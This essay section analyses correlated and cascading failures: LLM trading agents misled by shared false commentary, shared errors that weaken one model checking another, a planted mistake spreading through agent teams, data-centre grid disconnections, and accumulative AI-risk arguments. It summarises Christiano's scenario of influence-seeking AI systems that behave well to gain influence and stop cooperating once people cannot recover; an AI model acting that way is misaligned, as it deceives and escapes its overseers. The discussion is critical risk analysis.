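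This was a common-cause failure that the researchers built into the experiment. Every agent read the same false claims and an instruction to act on them, so the result mostly measures how far the models trusted what they read. Each market contained only one kind of model, so the experiment could not show whether a mixture would have done better, and the researchers ran each version with false commentary only three times. Traders in real markets read different sources, hold many assets and can profit by betting against a mistaken crowd. Still, the experiment shows that agents can improve a market when their information is good, but make it perform worse than random trading would when they all rely on the same bad information.

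Ross and colleagues cite broader evidence that models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On four-option questions, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Some of this agreement may come from misleading questions that steer every good model towards the same wrong answer. Using models from several suppliers probably reduces shared errors, but by less than the number of suppliers suggests.

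Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one model check another. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 5% of cases and a second model misses 10% of mistakes. If their blind spots are unrelated, 0.5% of cases end in an undetected mistake. If they share blind spots and the checker misses 60% of the first model's mistakes, the figure is 3%. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, make the same argument about models that supervise other models, and recommend more varied kinds of oversight. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

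### Errors that pass from agent to agent

AI agents can also pass errors to each other directly, because one agent's output often becomes another's input. Xie, Zhu and colleagues studied this in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), using six software frameworks for building teams of agents. Each team had three or four agents with roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer. The researchers planted one mistake, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. They then counted the agents that repeated the mistake or relied on it, leaving out any that mentioned it only to reject it.

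In five of the frameworks, the mistake reached every agent in every run. In the sixth, where each agent handed its work to the next in a chain, it reached 89.2% on average. Adding a reviewer did not reliably stop it. The starting point mattered much more in two frameworks where a coordinator directed the other agents. A mistake planted in the coordinator reached the whole team, but one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of agents on average in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

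Xie and colleagues also propose a rule for when an error will grow. Let β be the probability that an agent adopts a false claim after reading it from another agent, and δ the probability that it later drops the claim. The number ρ measures how heavily the agents read each other's messages (it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording who reads whom). A small error should grow if

βρ > δ

This resembles a propagation rate above one. In a test with five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4, and the fitted values of 0.37 for β and 0.025 for δ put the team far above the threshold. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the rule predicts no growth. Yet the claim reached 92% of the agents in a five-agent chain, because a claim can travel the length of a chain without returning to an agent that has seen it. The fitted values also come from tests with a meaningless codeword, which measure whether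 agents copy something rather than whether they believe it.

The mistake spread at very high rates in the main experiment partly because it began in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow and which this one had no obvious reason to doubt. When the researchers instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom affected the finished work in most settings, although in one it did so in 47% of runs. The researchers also argue that errors become harder to correct as work proceeds, but their measure counts the false material produced before a correction, which naturally increases the later the correction comes.

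A filter between the agents split each message into separate claims, compared them with claims it had already confirmed, and returned contradictory ones to the sender. In tests that included disguised falsehoods, it kept the false claim out of the finished work in 89 to 94% of runs, depending on how strictly it checked. When the researchers left detection running but stopped the filter from blocking or returning messages, the figure fell to 3%.

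An operator that controls the whole team of agents can install such a filter, but this is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. By contrast, the E-Mini traded on a single exchange in 2010, and that exchange had the authority to halt trading for everyone at once.

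### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described a much larger failure of this kind in his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In his scenario, society hands more and more work to automated systems that perform well in ordinary conditions. Some learned in training to seek influence, and they behave well because that earns them more of it. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster puts a few systems in situations unlike their training, and they fail. Their failures worsen the disturbance, which puts more systems in unfamiliar conditions. Once people could no longer recover from the breakdown, the influence-seeking systems would have little reason to keep cooperating.

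The market simulation supports one assumption behind this scenario, that good performance in calm conditions can be a poor guide to performance under stress. Agents that always traded in the right direction after neutral commentary often traded in the wrong direction after false commentary. Similarly, power line outages spread much more readily in bad weather. But a war or a cyberattack would affect a hospital, a bank and a port differently, and would not cause all their systems to make the same mistake.

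There is less evidence that AI failures would feed on each other across society. The flash crash fed on itself through trading volume and price, but within linked financial markets. Ross and colleagues supplied the false information from outside the market, and Xie and colleagues followed one planted mistake through teams of three or four agents. Neither experiment tested whether one group's failure can create the shock that makes another group fail, which is the step Christiano's cascade depends on.

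The flash crash is also weak evidence that a failure could be irreversible. Prices recovered in less than half an hour because an exchange could halt trading, buyers could return, and nothing physical needed repair. Christiano's outcome would require people to depend so heavily on automated systems that they could neither stop them nor do the work without them, and none of these studies measured that dependence.

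None of these cases involved systems that sought influence, either. The high-frequency traders kept to their usual strategies, the simulated traders accepted the commentary as true, and the agents in the teams accepted their instructions. Automated systems can therefore fail together without hidden aims. In Christiano's scenario, though, hidden aims are a large part of why people could not regain control. Testing for such aims would require evidence on whether AI systems behave differently when they expect human oversight to fail.

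## AI in critical infrastructure and the argument for accumulative risk

A large power failure could be the kind of shock that sets off Christiano's scenario, and AI affects the chance of such a failure in two ways. AI systems run in data centres, which are among the power grid's largest customers, and operators of power, water and transport networks are starting to use AI to run those networks. Data centres have already caused recorded disturbances on the grid, while the concern about operators' use of AI is mostly about the future.

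### How a brief voltage dip disconnects a data centre

When a power line short-circuits, the voltage nearby drops until protective equipment disconnects the line, usually within a tenth of a second. A lamp may only flicker, but computers and their cooling equipment can shut down. Data centres therefore have backup systems that take over the moment the voltage drops.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how these backup power systems respond to voltage dips. Battery systems carry the load briefly and return it to the grid once the voltage recovers. Other sites use a flywheel that supplies power while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand. Some battery systems also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, keep the site on backup power until someone reconnects it.

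Counting voltage dips works badly with another automatic system. Many faults clear by themselves, so grid equipment reconnects a tripped line after a short wait. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kV line in Northern Virginia and left a permanent fault. The equipment at both ends of the line kept trying to reconnect it, which produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand dropped off the grid, although the utility's equipment did not disconnect any of it. Roughly 1,260 MW of that demand dropped off at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

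A sudden loss of demand unbalances the grid. Turbines briefly keep delivering the same power, and the surplus speeds up the generators, which raises the frequency. Voltage also rises, because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power while the capacitors that support voltage under heavy load keep supplying it. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and the voltage at 7% above its nominal level. Neither was dangerous, but NERC noted that planners had long prepared for suddenly losing a large amount of generation, but not this much demand.

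### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

A larger event followed two years later in the same area, which has the world's biggest cluster of data centres. At 07:56 a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. Early reports put the lost demand at more than 3,000 MW, but PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, later raised the figure to about 3,800 MW, or 3.8% of the demand it was serving (Utility Dive, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, 2026). The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 the standard allows (Wharton, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, 2026). The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

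The data centres disconnected together because they were all exposed to the same voltage dips and many had similar settings. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, argued in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that operators had copied the same designs from campus to campus, so "correlated design produced correlated tripping." No individual setting was wrong for the building it protected, and the same was true of the relays that sped up the 2003 blackout.

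A short cascade may also have occurred. PJM reported that 2,970 MW of demand disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. When high voltage disconnects demand, the voltage rises further, a feedback loop much like the one that brought down the Iberian grid. If PJM's explanation is right, each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 more, and the second wave did not cause a third. Capacitors disconnected automatically, nearby generators absorbed reactive power, and operators switched in two reactors to lower the voltage.

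But the two waves may not be linked in this way. In the preliminary timeline from Dominion Energy, the local utility, each loss came within ten seconds of another attempt to reconnect the broken line, so fresh voltage dips could explain the second wave as well as the first. Dominion's log also conflicts with Wharton's readings for the whole PJM grid, which show demand at its lowest at 07:56:45, almost a minute before the log's second wave. Until someone resolves this mismatch, the cascade is a plausible but unconfirmed interpretation.

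PJM's descriptions became more serious over the following months. It first reported no effect on reliability, and in August no significant effect. In September, PJM (2026) reported no "unresolvable reliability impacts", and a senior manager called this kind of operation unsustainable. By November, while asking for new rules, PJM (2026) wrote that such events had posed "serious threats" to the grid. These statements are compatible, because a grid can absorb one disturbance without damage and still be at risk from a bigger one.

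It is unclear how much of this involved AI, because the published figures do not separate AI from cloud storage, web traffic or other computing. The backup systems would have reacted the same way whatever the computers were doing. AI contributes mainly by increasing the number and size of data centres.

### Rules on ride-through

Ride-through means staying connected to the grid during brief disturbances like these. In July 2026 NERC's mandatory standards did not apply to data centres. NERC had issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on 4 May. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) listed seven actions for grid companies, including collecting the settings of data centres' backup systems, working out which faults could remove the most demand, and installing recorders to capture what happens. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for not taking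 the actions.

On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) directed NERC, in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), to file enforceable standards by the end of the year and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. PJM said in August that the first standards would not set minimum ride-through levels, which it expected in 2027. Texas's own ride-through rules took effect on 1 August. A draft NERC paper recommends them as a baseline for the rest of the country, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

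NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Under PJM's proposal, computing sites of 50 MW or more would have to ride through specified disturbances in voltage and frequency from 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones within a year. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event, which is believable because protective equipment cleared every fault within two or three cycles of the current, or about a twentieth of a second.

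The deadline for existing sites may be harder to meet. Savalia supports ride-through but warns that some installed equipment cannot do it and some of the necessary changes would take years. The rule for new sites probably matters more, because they could account for three-quarters of such demand in PJM by 2030. PJM serves about 10,000 MW of it now and forecasts up to 30,000 MW of additions by then.

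### AI in the control room

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that AI is becoming essential to running America's energy grid, transport and communications. AI in turn needs electricity, water, data centres and telecommunications. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which exposed them to cyberattacks they still struggle to handle. They also expect AI to displace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to step in when something goes wrong. They want safeguards in place before changes become too expensive.

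In the model of interdependent networks by Buldyrev and colleagues, abrupt collapse requires both that the networks depend on each other and that each part fails as soon as its partner does. The Virginia events are evidence that data centres do not fail as soon as the grid does. The data centres there switched to their own generators and, if anything, left the grid too readily. This protection is temporary, because batteries last only long enough to start the generators and the generators need fuel. But a failure that takes days to spread gives people far more time to respond than one that takes seconds.

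Whether infrastructure would fail without AI depends on what the AI does. If it forecasts demand or suggests settings, operators can return to older methods when it stops. If it controls equipment directly and nobody can take over, the equipment may stop too, and the model's assumption that infrastructure fails without AI becomes realistic. An AI tool that fails unnoticed may be worse than one that visibly stops, as the silent alarm failure in Ohio was.

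Manual operation also needs people who know how to do it. A utility that kept its manual controls but lost the staff who could use them would have no working backup. This makes the displacement of workers the most worrying part of the Carnegie argument, more so than the mutual dependence. Utilities could measure the problem by switching off their AI tools in a drill and timing how long they can keep the service running.

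Relying on a shared supplier is a separate danger. Pendleton and colleagues warned in an earlier paper about the concentration of computing in a few large cloud companies, and they point to several big outages since. Utilities that all rented one company's AI model would run the same risk of a common-cause failure.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

The gradual loss of skilled operators would barely show in a record of outages. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that many such changes could together threaten civilisation. She defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In the usual account, a single superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, causes this suddenly. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from many AI systems gradually weaken society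 until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

The argument has four premises. Different AI systems cause local harm in different parts of society. The effects spread through particular connections, for example from employment to politics. Harms from separate sources then make each other worse. As these harms build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption does more lasting damage than the last.

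Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a 2040 scenario she calls the "perfect storm". Fabricated media have made reasoned public debate almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Governments of every kind practise mass surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival blocs led by the United States and China have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot coordinate a response. Errors in AI systems spread the disruption to hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

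She distinguishes her scenario from a sudden takeover in three ways. Its harm comes from many sources rather than one. It involves ordinary AI systems that each affect only some parts of society, rather than a superintelligent system that could reach almost all of it. And its harm grows unevenly, with partial recoveries before the final collapse, whereas a takeover accelerates in one direction from the start. The third difference is not clear-cut, because in her own account of a takeover the system gains computing power step by step, with each gain making the next easier, and her accumulative scenario also ends in a sudden collapse. The number of sources therefore distinguishes the two scenarios better than speed does.

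A bigger problem is the size of the scenario's shock. Kasirzadeh writes in her introduction that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a weakened society, but blackouts across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. To show that the accumulated harms matter, she would need to compare the effects of the same shock on a society with those harms and one without them. The investigators of the 2003 blackout applied the same kind of test to its causes. The scenario would support her hypothesis much better if the same chain of events began with a small attack of a kind that utilities now survive.

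She also treats different kinds of cascade as one. She cites Buldyrev and colleagues for the idea that local failures can overload other parts of a network, but their model doesn't include overload. The distinction matters in practice because spare capacity helps against overload but would do little for a hospital that has lost the only system able to read its records.

### Whether her replies succeed

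One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

This reply explains how a collapse could spread quickly and widely, but not why it would be permanent. Economies and supply chains recovered from the worst of the pandemic's disruption, so the example is some evidence against her view. Connections also help systems recover, as when neighbouring grids supply the power to restart one after a blackout. She could argue more convincingly that a worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected neighbours to help, but she would still have to show that people could not rebuild from local resources over decades.

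The other objection is that so many interacting harms would be impossible to track or predict, so the hypothesis would be useless for prevention. Kasirzadeh answers that complexity is an advantage because it makes her model more realistic, and that it calls for monitoring critical thresholds and early warning signs. She is right that a complicated risk can be real, and that a simple story about one rogue machine may be easier to analyse only because it leaves so much out. But monitoring requires knowing what to measure and what level should cause concern. Kasirzadeh leaves setting the thresholds to other work, and describes modelling the feedback between harms as a major challenge that remains.

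### Can anyone measure the build-up?

Dobson and Carreras could estimate a propagation rate for power line outages because they had records of thousands of them, each clearly defined and timed. No comparable data exist for accumulated social harm. Nobody has defined a unit of lost trust or worked out how far trust falls when unemployment rises by a given amount. There is also only one world economy to observe, and it has not collapsed in the way the hypothesis describes.

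A simple calculation shows which numbers are missing. Suppose that AI adds an amount h of new damage to society each year. Let g be the share of existing damage that remains a year later, including any further damage it has caused. If the damage is now D, next year it will be

gD + h

If g is below one, the damage does not grow forever. It levels off at

h/(1 − g)

This has the same form as the expected size of a cascade, and the damage likewise grows without limit if g is one or more. Society can therefore suffer harm every year without becoming steadily weaker, provided that people repair the damage fast enough. Kasirzadeh's diagram of her hypothesis shows a jagged line that dips in places but rises overall. She presents it as an illustration, and the overall rise depends on an assumption about g.

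Her hypothesis also needs a threshold, the level of earlier damage beyond which society cannot recover from a given shock. The bigger the shock, the lower the threshold. For an attack on three continents' power grids, it might be close to zero, in which case the earlier damage would explain very little. No one has estimated g, h or the threshold for society as a whole, so the hypothesis cannot yet yield a probability or a date.

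A system can weaken slowly until a trigger makes it fail, as the power grid did before the 2003 blackout. But engineers could use the N-1 rule to measure that grid's shrinking margin, and similar measurements are possible in parts of society. Hospitals can time how long they can treat patients without their computers, and regulators can count how many banks rely on the same AI supplier. If services took longer each year to recover from faults of the same size, that would be a warning sign, though not proof that a worldwide collapse was near.

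Kasirzadeh recommends that regulators in separate sectors monitor the effects of AI and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced systems. These measures would be useful even if the worst outcome were a severe but recoverable crisis. She also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophes that are not existential.

### Losing influence without a collapse

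In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how disaster could develop slowly, without a trigger. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they have needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Political scientists have made a similar argument about states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and often give them less say.

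The effects could reinforce each other. Companies that earn their income from AI could use it to shape laws, and those laws could speed the replacement of workers, who would then have less money and fewer ways to object. This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system seeking power. People might eventually lose the economic and political means to reverse the change.

Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but here they may keep working very well while serving people less and less. Economic output could rise and the power supply could stay reliable throughout. Backup generators, manual controls and drills would offer no protection, and measures of resilience would not detect the problem. Signs of it would appear elsewhere, for example in the share of income that people earn from work, or in whether governments still change course when voters object. Like Kasirzadeh's,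 this argument lacks a measured rate or threshold. Its claim that the change would be permanent has a clearer basis than hers, because the people who would have to reverse the change are losing the power to do so.
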